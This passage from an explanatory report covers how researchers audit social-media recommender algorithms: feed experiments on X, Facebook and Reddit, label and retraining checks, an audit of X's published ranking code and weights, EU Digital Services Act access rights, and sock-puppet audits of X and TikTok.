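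The changed feeds did not improve well-being, empathy or knowledge of the news, even when the extension added news. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD. The drop was largest with Add News, followed by Challenging Stereotypes, both of which added posts from accounts that users did not follow. Add News also had the largest effect on polarisation.

Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. If X's ranking had already maximized time spent, outsiders with a browser extension should not have been able to increase it.

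### Switching the algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested X's whole algorithm rather than a ranker that targeted particular kinds of post. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned American users to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The results cover 4,965 people. Switching feeds changes both which posts users see and their order, and the researchers did not alter any individual label or weight, so the experiment cannot show what any particular one contributed.

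About a quarter of participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand. The table shows what happened to them and to the rest.

| | Chronological, stayed | Chronological, switched on | Algorithmic, stayed | Algorithmic, switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
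| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on moved an index of users' opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching it off had no measurable effect. Neither change altered affective polarisation or party loyalty.

Gauthier and colleagues trace the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed more conservative posts and activists than the chronological feed, and far fewer news organisations. People who switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative activists. If they had then gone back to the chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points higher than expected from their feeds before the change and the feeds of people who never switched. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the accounts they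 already followed.

A change in recommendations can therefore last without any retraining, because users still follow the accounts they found through it. The same could happen on a video app if viewers start to follow a celebrity they first saw in a sleep reminder. But people who choose a chronological feed may differ from others in ways the researchers could not measure, such as wanting more control, and this could explain part of the asymmetry.

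### The 2020 election studies

Researchers working with Meta had earlier switched a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from algorithmic to chronological feeds during the 2020 US election. According to *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), these users spent substantially less time on the platforms. They saw more political and more untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes did not measurably change over three months. Related experiments that removed reshared posts or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources also changed what people saw without detectable effects on polarisation.

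These null results are important evidence against the idea that any large change in a feed quickly changes people's politics. They are weaker evidence that the algorithms had no influence. The chronological experiment switched the algorithm off for people who had long been using it, and switching in that direction had no effect on X either. The experiment also changed several things at once. A feed with fewer insults but more untrustworthy stories might affect people in opposite ways that cancel out.

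Researchers also dispute which algorithm the experiment tested. In 2024, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues objected in *Science* that Facebook had made emergency changes to its ranking after the election to slow false claims of voter fraud. These changes reduced misinformation in the control group's feeds, so the normal algorithm may compare less favourably with a chronological feed than the study suggests. The objection mainly concerns what people saw and doesn't show that their attitudes would have changed under the normal ranking, but it limits the null result to an unusual period. Gauthier and colleagues note that platforms can alter their algorithms during any study without telling the researchers, which applies to their own work too.

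### From reordered feeds to retrained models

None of the experiments on political attitudes changed the labels or sample weights from which a platform's models learn. Company tests have changed them, for example when Kuaishou trained its ranker on questionnaire answers, but these tests measured satisfaction and app use over about a week. Facebook changed its live value model for everyone when it removed the weight on angry reactions, but the published accounts give no randomised estimate of the effect on attitudes.

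The reordering experiments mainly show how people respond to a given feed. Users would presumably react in much the same way if a retrained model produced the same feed as Piccardi and colleagues' extension, but training on a new label may not produce that feed. The extension in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge worked with the top 30 to 50 items the platform had already chosen, whereas a retrained model can also change which items reach that stage. The retrained model predicts the new label with some error, and it may weigh that prediction against watch time or likes. An extension that applies a classifier directly to each post avoids both problems.

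A platform also keeps learning from users' choices. If users respond to a calmer feed by clicking on the few angry posts that remain, a system trained on clicks may offer more of them, and the extension has to keep moving them down the feed. The sleep-reminder experiment suggests that a change can even end up working against its purpose.

Other people adapt too, as some political parties said they had done after Facebook changed its ranking in 2018. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that people learn from ranking what kinds of message spread, which gradually changes what anyone can see. Politicians and publishers have no reason to post differently when an experiment alters only a few thousand scattered feeds. Stray and colleagues expect polarisation to fall further if a platform adopted such rankings for everyone, because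 creators would adjust and because the extension could not reach phones, where most people use social media. That is plausible, but creators could also learn to imitate the signs of a constructive post without being constructive, and no experiment has yet measured which response would dominate.

A platform could test how labels affect users' choices by training two models on different labels and assigning them at random to whole regions or communities, so that people mostly interact with others whose feeds follow the same rules. It would have to run both models for months, train each only on data from its own users, and survey those users as well as count their clicks.

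## Auditing from inside: data, labels and code

An auditor with access to a recommender's data and code can look for a bias where it enters the system. The easiest checks need only a document and a sample of the log, while the hardest requires retraining the model. It makes sense to start with the labels, because an error there affects every later stage.

### Checking the labels

The auditor first needs the written definition of the label and the code that applies it. For the invented short-video app, the definition is "1 if the user watched to the end, 0 otherwise". The auditor can apply this rule to 10,000 raw log entries and compare the results with the labels in the training data. Any mismatch means the code doesn't follow the rule. The definition should also cover awkward cases, such as a lost connection in the last second, because the code must label those views somehow.

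The next check is to compare label rates, the share of showings labelled 1, across groups of content. Suppose viewers finish 30 per cent of videos in each of two languages, but the player on older phones reports only half of the finished views. Older phones account for 10 per cent of showings in the first language and 60 per cent in the second.

| Share labelled 1 | Newer phones | Older phones | All phones |
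|---|---|---|---|
| First language | 30% | 15% | 28.5% |
| Second language | 30% | 15% | 21% |

Splitting the rates by phone shows that the player is a more likely cause of the gap between languages than the appeal of the videos. The last column alone suggests that videos in the second language are less appealing. A gap that remains after every such split may reflect a real difference in interest, or a label that suits one kind of content better than another.

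To check a label, the auditor needs judgements that don't depend on it, for example from asking a random sample of viewers whether they were satisfied. Suppose the label counts finishing a video as satisfaction, and 70 of 100 satisfied clip viewers finished the clip, but only 25 of 100 satisfied documentary viewers finished the documentary. The label then misses 30 per cent of the good experiences with clips and 75 per cent of those with documentaries. If 30 of 100 dissatisfied clip viewers and five of 100 dissatisfied documentary viewers also finished, the label is right 70 per cent of the time for clips and 60 per cent for documentaries. The 10-point gap in accuracy is therefore much smaller than the 45-point gap in missed good experiences.

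Surveys have the same non-response problem as Kuaishou's questionnaires. When a language model supplies the labels, the auditor should also measure how well people agree on them, because the model can't match everyone's judgment when people disagree.

### The retraining test

The auditor then needs the weights. Re-sorting saved requests is enough to test a weight in a value model, but testing a label or a sample weight means retraining:

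1. Save a copy of the training log, the code and a set of past requests with their candidate videos.
2. Choose the outcome in advance, such as the share of top-ten places that go to documentaries.
3. Train several models with the current settings, changing only the random seed, which fixes the starting parameters and the order of the examples.
4. Train the same number of models with one label or weight changed.
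5. Have every model rank the saved requests, and compare the two averages.

The third step is necessary because training twice on the same data rarely produces the same model. Suppose the five models with current settings give documentaries 11.6, 12.3, 12.0, 11.9 and 12.2 per cent of places, and the five with a changed label give them 12.9, 13.4, 12.8, 13.3 and 13.1 per cent. The averages are 12.0 and 13.1. With *k* runs on each side and standard deviations *s*₁ and *s*₂ between runs, the standard error of the difference is

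$$\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2}{k}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.27^2 + 0.25^2}{5}} \approx 0.17$$

The change therefore added 1.1 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.7 to 1.5. An auditor who trained only one model of each kind could have found anything from 0.5 to 1.8 points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs, so the number of runs needed rises quickly as the effects to be detected get smaller.

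Even this example requires ten complete training runs. A smaller model or a shorter log would reduce the computation, but the weights may then have different effects. Systems that learn continuously have no natural starting point, so the auditor has to restore an old copy of the model and replay the log from there.

Like other offline tests, this one covers only the first round of recommendations. Only a live experiment can measure how users respond and what the system then learns.

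### Tracing a prediction to its examples

A retraining test requires the auditor to suspect a particular label or weight. Tracing works in the other direction, starting from a strange prediction and looking for the examples behind it. Removing example *n* changes the prediction for a case *x* by approximately

$$\Delta \hat{y}(x) \approx w_n \, \nabla \hat{y}(x)^{\top} H^{-1} \, \nabla \ell_n$$

Here ∇ℓ is the rate at which the example's penalty changes with the model's parameters, ∇ŷ is the rate at which the prediction changes with them, and *H* measures how sharply the total penalty over the data set rises as the parameters move away from their fitted values. In the simplest model, which predicts the average of 100 equally weighted labels, the formula reduces to (ŷ − *y*)/100. If the average is 0.2, the formula gives a drop of 0.008 in the prediction when one label of 1 is removed, close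 to the exact drop of about 0.0081.

An auditor could apply this method to a video in the second language with a suspiciously low score and add up the training examples' effects on that score by type of phone. If examples from older phones accounted for most of the reduction, the auditor would have reason to suspect the faulty player, even if nobody had thought of it before. The approximation assumes that training has converged and that each example has little effect, and it can be inaccurate for large neural networks. The auditor should therefore confirm the finding by correcting the suspect labels and retraining.

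### Walking back through X's code

Outsiders seldom have this kind of access. X is a partial exception because it has published much of its recommender's code, first in March 2023, when it was still called Twitter. In November 2026, Bekavac and Mayer of the University of St. Gallen reported an audit of that code as it stood after a large update in September 2025. They cite a review of 176 algorithm audits, of which only one, on news apps, had inspected source code.

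The code has about 615,000 lines, far too many to read in full. Bekavac and Mayer first used X's announcements to list the components worth inspecting. They then started where the code assembles the user's timeline and worked backwards, following each decision to whatever produced it. They stopped when they found the answer in the code or reached what they call a dead end, where the code depended on something X had not published.

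They also checked whether the running system could reach each piece of code. This mattered because X had left old code in place. Three disused pipelines refer to 36 parameters that the current code doesn't define. All 36 appear in the July 2023 version, including switches for filtering out posts from "competitor" accounts. Without the check, an auditor could have reported these parameters as hidden parts of the current system.

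Bekavac and Mayer sort the components that remain into four classes.

| Class | What an auditor can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I: fully inspectable | The rule and its numbers | Posts older than 48 hours drop out |
| II: parameter-dependent | The rule, but not the numbers in use | A penalty for posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow |
| III: interface only | A request to another system and the form of its answer | The labels that X's language model, Grok, gives each post |
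| IV: opaque | Only a name | A table of "evergreen" posts |

Several classes can apply to one post. Suppose a paying user writes a reply, and X considers showing it to someone who doesn't follow that user. The code drops the reply if it is too old (Class I). An external model predicts 15 reactions (Class III), and the code combines them using weights set elsewhere (Class II). The code then multiplies the score by 0.75 because the viewer doesn't follow the author, and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply. That leaves 56 per cent of the score, unless X has changed the default factors.

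The audit found 13 dead ends in code that the system can reach.

| Area | Missing pieces |
|---|---|
| Ranking | The main ranking model, Navi; an alternative model, Phoenix; the service that matches posts to interests; the settings and data behind authors' reputation scores; the values of 30 ranking weights |
| Grok | How it produces its labels; the label definitions; the identities of its topic categories |
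| Evergreen content | How X fills the table of posts; how it fills the index of videos |
| Other | How accounts get gold, grey and legacy verification; the product behind the video carousel; the switches that turn Grok, Phoenix and other parts on or off |

All 30 ranking weights in X's published code default to 0.0. With those values, the weighted sum would give every post the same score, so X must set the real weights elsewhere. The permitted ranges are little help, because 22 of the weights can be anywhere between −10,000 and 10,000, so readers can't even tell whether those reactions count for or against a post.

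### Grok's labels and the paid check mark

When X switches the feature on, Grok attaches 13 annotations to each post. Some feed filters that remove gore, adult content, spam and violence, and others feed the ranking model. The code contains names such as "slop" and "low quality" but doesn't define them, and a name is weak evidence of what a label measures. Bekavac and Mayer mention finding the websites of the BBC and the Associated Press on a "safety blocklist" in the files of Meta's Muse agent.

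Publishing Grok's instructions would not fully solve this problem. Grok labels each post once and X stores the result, but Grok might label the same post differently a second time. An auditor therefore also needs a sample of the stored labels. The checks on label rates and independent judgements would then work for "low quality" as they do for "watched to the end".

Another annotation classifies posts by political inclination, with values including left, right and neutral. According to a comment in the code, it "does not affect the recommendations", and Bekavac and Mayer found no filter, ranking factor or model input in the release that uses it. The code can also log how many posts of each kind a viewer received, together with the viewer's ID, but this logging is off by default. The release supports X's statement about ranking, but it cannot show whether the live system keeps such logs or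 whether unpublished services use them for advertising or training.

The paid check mark shows how a model input can replace an explicit weight. In 2023, if a post's author paid for "Blue", the code multiplied the post's score by 4 for viewers who followed the author and by 2 for those who didn't. By 2025, these boosts had been removed or remained only in code that no longer ran. The author's paid status had become an input to the ranking model, which could learn to raise or lower scores because of it. Anyone could read the old boosts in the code, but to measure any effect of paid status in the new system, an auditor would need to run the model on the same posts with that status switched on and off.

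Bekavac and Mayer describe all this only as evidence about the published code, because they could not observe which parts were running or with what settings. Tests with artificial accounts can help show whether a tilt exists, and researchers can then look in the code for a possible source.

### What X published in 2026

In January 2026, X started a second, rewritten repository, which the audit didn't cover. Its introductory file, xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), describes the code as of 15 May. Phoenix, now the main ranker, predicts 15 actions. The file gives the value model's formula and the signs of its weights but not their sizes.

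Researchers were unimpressed with the January code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). The May update added a small trained version of Phoenix, so outsiders could at least run the ranker. It also added Grox, a set of classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam and categorizing posts.

xAI describes the new system as having "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". If so, reading the code tells an auditor less than before, because more of the system's preferences come from its training data. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026) carries the argument that Elon Musk, X's owner, no longer needs programmers to write his views into the algorithm, since a model that learns from engagement will favour angry and populist posts anyway. That is a plausible mechanism, but the code alone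 cannot confirm it.

Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that the value model's weights were released on 13 August 2026. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk through the new code, counts about 60 predictions, each with its own weight. The weights have since changed repeatedly. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, who follows each release, lists four increases in the penalty for "not interested" between August and early December. The last two columns show each weight divided by the weight of a like.

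| Predicted action | August | December | August, in likes | December, in likes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 | 1 | 1 |
| Copying the link | 20 | 20 | 40 | 28 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 | −86 | −79 |
| Report | −234 | −234 | −468 | −331 |

The penalty for "not interested" has grown by 29 per cent since August, but the weight of a like has grown by 42 per cent, so "not interested" now counts for less relative to a like. An auditor who checked only the "not interested" row of the weight table would wrongly conclude that it counts for more.

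The weights apply to predicted chances, not to counts. If someone had a 5 per cent chance of liking a post and a 0.01 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of a like added 0.025 points and the chance of a report subtracted 0.023. Many people wrongly concluded that one report cancelled 468 likes in August. According to comments in the code, rare actions need large weights to have any influence.

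The August code also contains hand-written rules, which are deliberate choices that anyone can now inspect. X reduces the score of each further post by the same author, to 62.5 per cent for the second and 43.75 per cent for the third. When the viewer and the author follow each other, the predicted chance of a reply earns a post an extra 15 points, on top of the usual 5.

### What remains undisclosed

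The public weights work together with labels whose criteria are still private. By December, X had added labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks, which Grok assigns. X's description of the reply-bait label reads, "Predicted replies are not counted when ranking this post in the Home timeline." Suppose a viewer has a 10 per cent chance of liking a mutual contact's post and a 2 per cent chance of replying. The predicted like and reply together add 0.47 points, but only 0.07 if Grok labels the post reply bait. Mick could not confirm that the rule is live because the final switch is missing from the public code.

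*What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the August release, lists other gaps, including the prompts for Grox, some rule files, several cut-offs that X replaced with 9.99, the live version of Phoenix and the way X builds a user's history of actions. An outsider can run the small model from May, but it will not reproduce the scores behind a real feed.

X has released its value model but disclosed little about the training choices that shape the predictions. These gaps matter most for labels and sample weights. xAI's file includes instructions for running a trained Phoenix model, but no information on which log entries counted as a click or a reply during training, how X treated posts that got no response, or whether some examples counted more than others. Without that information and the training data, nobody outside X can run a retraining test.

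X users can now see some of the labels on their own posts. Those who have posted at least ten times in a month can download a file showing whether X applied any, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, which quotes a TechCrunch report. If enough volunteers pooled their files, researchers could compare label rates between groups, though volunteers may not be typical users.

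Nobody outside X can confirm from the public code alone that the live system matches it. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that Musk promised in July to invite third parties to check this. An auditor could run the public code inside X on a sample of real requests and compare the results with what users received.

### What European law lets auditors demand

The EU's Digital Services Act gives auditors rights that don't depend on a company's goodwill. Its strictest rules apply to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU.

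- **Article 27** requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language, including why some matter more than others.
- **Articles 34 and 35** require the largest platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as harm to elections, public health or minors. The design of the recommender is one of the factors they must consider.
- **Article 38** requires them to offer at least one feed that isn't based on profiling.
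- **Article 40** lets regulators demand data and an explanation of how a recommender works. It also gives vetted researchers access to non-public data they need to study systemic risks.

None of these articles mentions training labels or sample weights. Article 27 probably doesn't require platforms to disclose them in any detail, since a platform can list "what you are likely to enjoy" as a main parameter without publishing the rule that defines enjoyment. Regulators have a stronger claim to this information, because the law's introductory recitals give training data and algorithms as examples of what regulators may request.

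Researchers' access is less certain. Bekavac and Mayer point out that Article 40 neither excludes nor mentions source code. Researchers requesting a label definition or a weight table would have to show why they need it to study a systemic risk. The code audit helps them turn a general worry into a request for a specific item, such as Grok's error rate for "low quality" or a sample of its stored labels. A platform can object that disclosure would endanger its security or trade secrets, but it must then propose another way to provide the data.

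Enforcement has not settled how far these rights go. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X 120 million euros for the misleading design of its paid check mark, shortcomings in its advertising archive, and obstacles to researchers' access to data. The decision did not concern ranking, even though the code from 2023 shows that the check mark once brought extra reach. Bekavac and Mayer note that the Commission has since opened a formal investigation into the risks of Grok's use in the EU.

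### The case for secrecy

Platforms have two main reasons to keep labels and weights private. Competitors could copy them, and people could use them to game the system. The second concern is real. Mick's thread on the December weights ends with long lists of what the algorithm "likes" and "doesn't like", written for people who want more reach. The danger is greatest for safety filters, because a spammer who knows the exact cut-off can stay just below it.

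But keeping weights secret does not prevent gaming. Facebook kept its points for comments confidential in 2018, yet publishers and political parties worked out what succeeded by watching their own results. Disclosing the weights may even reduce the advantage of large publishers, which have the resources to run experiments. A platform can also publish some numbers and withhold others, as X did when it released its ranking weights but blanked out several cut-offs.

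Companies have a stronger trade-secret argument for withholding a trained model, which may have cost a great deal to build, than for withholding a short table of weights. X has released its table under a licence that lets anyone reuse it, so at least one company thinks the commercial risk is acceptable. A rival that copied the table would still lack X's users and data.

Both arguments are mainly objections to publication, which an audit doesn't require. A regulator or vetted researcher can inspect labels under a duty of confidentiality, run the retraining test on the company's own computers and publish only the results. Some risk of leaks remains, and readers have to trust an auditor whose evidence they cannot check. Publishing the label definitions and weight tables, but not the raw logs, live models or spam cut-offs, would leave readers with less to take on trust. Published tables also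 need regular updates. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* pointed out after the 2023 release that platforms often adjust their weights, and that Twitter had already changed its file once.

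## Auditing from outside: accounts, users and experiments

Researchers without access to a platform's data or code can only change what a feed responds to, such as an account's viewing history, and record what it shows. The table lists the main methods.

| Method | What the auditor varies | What the auditor measures | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial accounts | What an account follows, watches or likes, or its age and location | The items in its feed | How the feed treats people with years of history |
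| Donated data | Nothing | What real users saw and did | Anything the platform didn't record; people who don't donate |
| Browser tool that records | Nothing | Real users' feeds, often with survey answers | Use on phones; people who refuse to install it |
| Browser tool that reorders | The order of posts, and sometimes the posts | Users' behaviour and attitudes | Posts the platform never sent |
| Ranked against chronological feed | Which feed an account opens | The difference in content | The label, weight or rule behind the difference |

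Researchers create artificial accounts, often called sock puppets, and use software to operate them. A researcher might open two accounts on the invented video app, have one watch football and the other lectures, and compare the next 500 videos recommended to each.

In data donation, real users request the data a company holds on them, as EU privacy law allows, and pass the file on to researchers. These files can cover phone use and the months before a study began, but researchers can't rerun those months with a different feed.

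A browser tool records the feed as it appears, which matters because some posts later disappear. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) compares what artificial accounts saw on TikTok and Instagram with what the platforms' research interfaces returned months later, after some posts had become unavailable through deletion, moderation or changed settings. In the Twitter study described earlier, Milli and colleagues used an extension that hid the page while it collected the ranked tweets, so that participants first saw them in the survey. People who install such tools are not typical users. In this study, 56 per cent of participants were Democrats and 53 per cent were under 35, compared with 43 and 33 per cent of Twitter users in a national election survey. An average over this sample would overstate any effect that is stronger among young Democrats.

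Researchers have also used some of the browser tools and feed comparisons in randomised experiments on users' attitudes, but an audit need only examine what the feed contains.

### Amplified compared with what?

Auditors often report their results as amplification, the relative difference between a ranked feed and a baseline:

$$A = \left(\frac{\text{share in the ranked feed}}{\text{share in the baseline}} - 1\right) \times 100\%$$

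Suppose 24 per cent of the posts in someone's ranked feed are about politics.

| Baseline | Political share | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Latest posts from accounts the user follows | 20% | +20% |
| All posts available that day | 8% | +200% |
| Posts the user says they want | 30% | −20% |

The same feed shows slightly more politics than a feed drawn from the accounts the user follows, three times as much as one drawn from all the posts on the platform, and less than the user wants.

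Most audits of X use the chronological feed because it is easy to obtain and reflects the user's decisions about whom to follow. But Milli and colleagues point out that following an account is a crude indication of what a user wants to see. Someone who follows a journalist may want only the angry posts, and a ranking that selects those would serve that person's wishes, so the researchers also asked participants about each tweet.

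The algorithm also influences the chronological feed. Users find many of the accounts they follow through recommendations, and if Clementson is right that people learn what to post from ranking, those accounts have already adapted their posts to it. A comparison with the chronological feed would then miss part of the algorithm's effect.

A baseline of all available posts doesn't depend on the user's choices, but outsiders rarely know everything that was available, and hardly anyone wants a random sample of it. What users say they want comes closest to what they value, but finding this out requires a survey, and users may want posts that are bad for other people.

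### Twitter's own experiment

Twitter could compare ranked and chronological feeds on a scale no outsider can match. When it introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it left a random 1 per cent of users on a chronological one. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021, published in a journal in 2022), Huszár, Belli and colleagues compared this group, which included nearly two million daily users, with a sample of users with the ranked feed.

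They measured reach, the share of users who saw at least one tweet from a given set. A tweet counted as seen if half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. From April to August 2020, they tracked 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries. In six of them, the ranking amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. The gap was widest in Canada, where the ranking amplified the Conservatives by 167 per cent and the Liberals by 43 per cent. In Germany the difference was not statistically significant. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones.

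When the researchers compared individual politicians instead of parties, they found no significant link between party and amplification. This is compatible with the party-level result because politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose two parties have two politicians each, and each politician reaches a different 10 per cent of users with chronological feeds, so each party reaches 20 per cent. Ranking doubles every politician's reach to 20 per cent. The first party's politicians still reach different people, so the party now reaches 40 per cent, an amplification of 100 per cent. The second party's politicians now both reach the same people, so the party still reaches 20 per cent, an amplification of zero.

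The experiment probably understates the effect of ranking, because users with the chronological feed still saw posts that others had found in their ranked feeds and shared. Twitter also used differences between the two groups to improve its ranking, so the algorithm under study kept changing.

### TikTok before the 2024 election

TikTok's main feed consists almost entirely of recommendations, so auditors get no obvious baseline from the accounts a user follows. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2025) instead compared artificial accounts with opposite histories. *Nature* published the study in 2026 as *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*.

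Each week from April to November 2024, researchers created 21 TikTok accounts that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. On the first day, an account watched up to 400 videos that favoured one party. For the next six days, it watched whatever TikTok recommended, in batches of ten with an hour's pause between them. A control group in Georgia skipped the first day. Of 567 runs, 323 lasted long enough to use. Three language models labelled the videos by majority vote from English transcripts, but only 22.8 per cent of the videos had one. In a check on a large sample, the videos without transcripts had a similar partisan mix.

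Republican accounts received about 11.5 per cent more content favouring their own party than Democratic accounts did, while Democratic accounts received about 7.5 per cent more content favouring the other side. Videos attacking Democrats accounted for much of the difference and were the most likely to reach accounts with the opposite history.

In the real recommendations, the share of Republican-aligned videos was about 20 percentage points higher than the share of Democratic-aligned ones. To test whether popularity could explain this gap, the researchers built 48 baselines by drawing videos at random with weights based on likes, comments, shares, followers and similar counts. None of the baselines came close to a Republican lead that large, and most leaned Democratic.

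This rules out a recommender that follows public popularity, but TikTok also uses signals that outsiders cannot see, such as how long people watch. Ibrahim and colleagues estimate that a hidden signal would have to favour Republican videos 9.4 times as strongly as comments, likes, plays and shares together do, which they think is unlikely. But the possibility remains open, because public counts are a poor guide to watch time and partly result from earlier recommendations.

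### Two audits of X

Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, ran 1,120 accounts on X from 5 to 28 November 2024. The language model GPT-4o operated the accounts using 14 invented personas, each with an age, a home town, an education and one of nine political types from the Pew Research Center. For each post, the model chose to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. Every account had four sessions a day on X's ranked feed and four on its chronological feed.

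| Content | Share of chronological feed | Amplification, all accounts | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% | −1.4% | −17.0% |
| Polarizing | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0% |

The change in left-leaning content was not statistically significant for accounts overall or for left-leaning accounts, nor was the change in toxic content for right-leaning accounts. Toxic content had the highest overall amplification in percentage terms, but this added only about 1.5 posts per 100, while the much smaller percentage amplification of political content added about 5.4.

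The ranked feed includes posts from accounts the user does not follow, so these figures combine the effects of ranking with those of a wider pool of posts. The chronological baseline also depends on X, because GPT-4o initially chose whom to follow from a page of X's suggestions. If those suggestions leaned right, the chronological feed would too, and the table would understate X's total influence.

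Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024), in *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, looked only at posts from accounts the user does not follow. These posts have no chronological feed to compare against. From October to mid-November 2024, they ran 120 accounts that never liked or clicked on anything. Four groups of 30 followed left-leaning media and politicians, right-leaning ones, a balanced set, or nobody. The balanced accounts were the baseline for the two partisan groups.

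They measured how often X recommended a given author per 1,000 posts, giving more weight to posts near the top, and added 1 to the numerator and denominator of the ratio before computing amplification. For an author who rose from 0.01 to 0.1 appearances, this reduces the computed amplification from 900 per cent to 9 per cent.

Left-leaning accounts saw more left-leaning authors and fewer right-leaning ones than the balanced accounts did, and right-leaning accounts saw the reverse. Morosini and colleagues found that X amplified right-leaning posts even for left-leaning accounts. Both findings can be true because the two studies use different baselines. Suppose right-leaning posts make up 5 per cent of a left-leaning account's chronological feed, 6 per cent of its ranked feed and 15 per cent of a balanced account's ranked feed. The share in the left-leaning account's ranked feed is then 20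 per cent higher than in its chronological feed, but 60 per cent lower than in the balanced account's ranked feed.

The accounts that followed nobody show what X recommends before it has information about a user's politics. Among the 20 authors shown to them most, right-leaning ones received 30.2 per cent of the exposure and left-leaning ones 12.9 per cent. New users see a clear tilt to the right, but right-leaning authors may also have been more active or popular on X at the time.

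### Artificial accounts are not people

A program can repeat the same behaviour exactly, which no real person does. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) describes this as a trade-off between control and realism. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising to minors on TikTok, gives typical examples of the lack of realism. Each simulated teenager had a new account and a single interest, while real teenagers have several interests and a long history with the app.

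Platforms also try to remove such accounts. TikTok stepped up its detection of bots after 11 November 2024, which ended Ibrahim and colleagues' data collection. Researchers therefore often disguise their accounts, as *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) explains. This can bring them into conflict with platform rules or the law.

Morosini and colleagues reply that some questions can be answered as long as the accounts all behave the same way, even if that behaviour isn't realistic. They gave each persona 80 accounts. Twenty kept the original profile, and three other groups of 20 differed from it only in age, gender or location. If GPT-4o likes too many angry posts, it does so in all four groups, and the error cancels out when the researchers compare them.

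On average, these profile changes had no statistically significant effect after correction for the number of tests. But for individual personas, 26 of 252 effects were significant, about twice as many as chance would produce, and joint tests confirmed that X's response varied between personas. This also weakens the reply, because if X responds to age differently depending on how an account behaves, the difference between two artificial accounts may not match the difference between two people who don't behave like those accounts.

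Other researchers try to make the accounts' histories more reliable. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) describes a method of cloning TikTok accounts so that researchers can test a different feed control on each copy, starting from the same history. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) checks whether TikTok had learned the political leaning of each of its 25 accounts, using about 60 recommended videos per account. Such checks are necessary because an auditor who wrongly assumes that TikTok counted an account's likes will misinterpret an unchanged feed. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that data obtained under EU privacy law suggested that TikTok may have ignored explicit actions, such as likes, in some tests.

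Evidence from real users so far mostly agrees with the audits. The tilt towards right-leaning posts on X matches what Gauthier and colleagues found, and the rise in polarizing posts fits Milli and colleagues' results. Ibrahim and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American TikTok users, and Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say their feeds had shifted towards content favouring their own party. This fits the audit, though people's impressions are weaker evidence than recorded feeds.

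Even a realistic audit can go out of date. The 2025 TikTok study repeated earlier tests after three years and found significantly different results. The work took about nine person-months, which helps explain why few audits are repeated.

### Testing recommenders in the laboratory

Outsiders can avoid bot detection by training ordinary recommenders on public data. This can show which patterns arise without anyone intending them, but it doesn't reveal what a particular platform does.

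In *On the Same Page?*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Doting (2026) used this approach to test whether recommenders already reflect users' personal values. Doting used data from Goodreads, a site where people review books. With a dictionary that links more than a thousand English words to Schwartz's ten basic values, Doting built two profiles for each user, one from the user's reviews and one from the descriptions of the books recommended to that user. Doting then compared the order of the values in the two profiles using Kendall's τ.

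Four standard recommenders that were given no value data produced a weak but positive match between their recommendations and users' values. The match improved when the recommenders also received users' value profiles. This suggests that reading behaviour carries some information about users' values but leaves much of it out.

Part of the match may come from subject matter. Someone who reviews many books about families will use words such as "care" and "loyal", whatever that person values, and so will descriptions of similar books. As with amplification, the result depends on a baseline. If most reviews and most descriptions mention kindness more often than power, even random recommendations will match most readers to some extent.

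Users can also try to make a recommender reflect their values by changing what they click. *Can We Steer the Black-Box?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CtrlBench-Rec, a benchmark that measures how well this works. Accounts run by language models try to find items from a target group, shift the recommendations towards a chosen mix of interests, or get the system to show items that are less popular. The accounts see only the recommendations. The recommenders are research models that run on film ratings and Amazon toy data.

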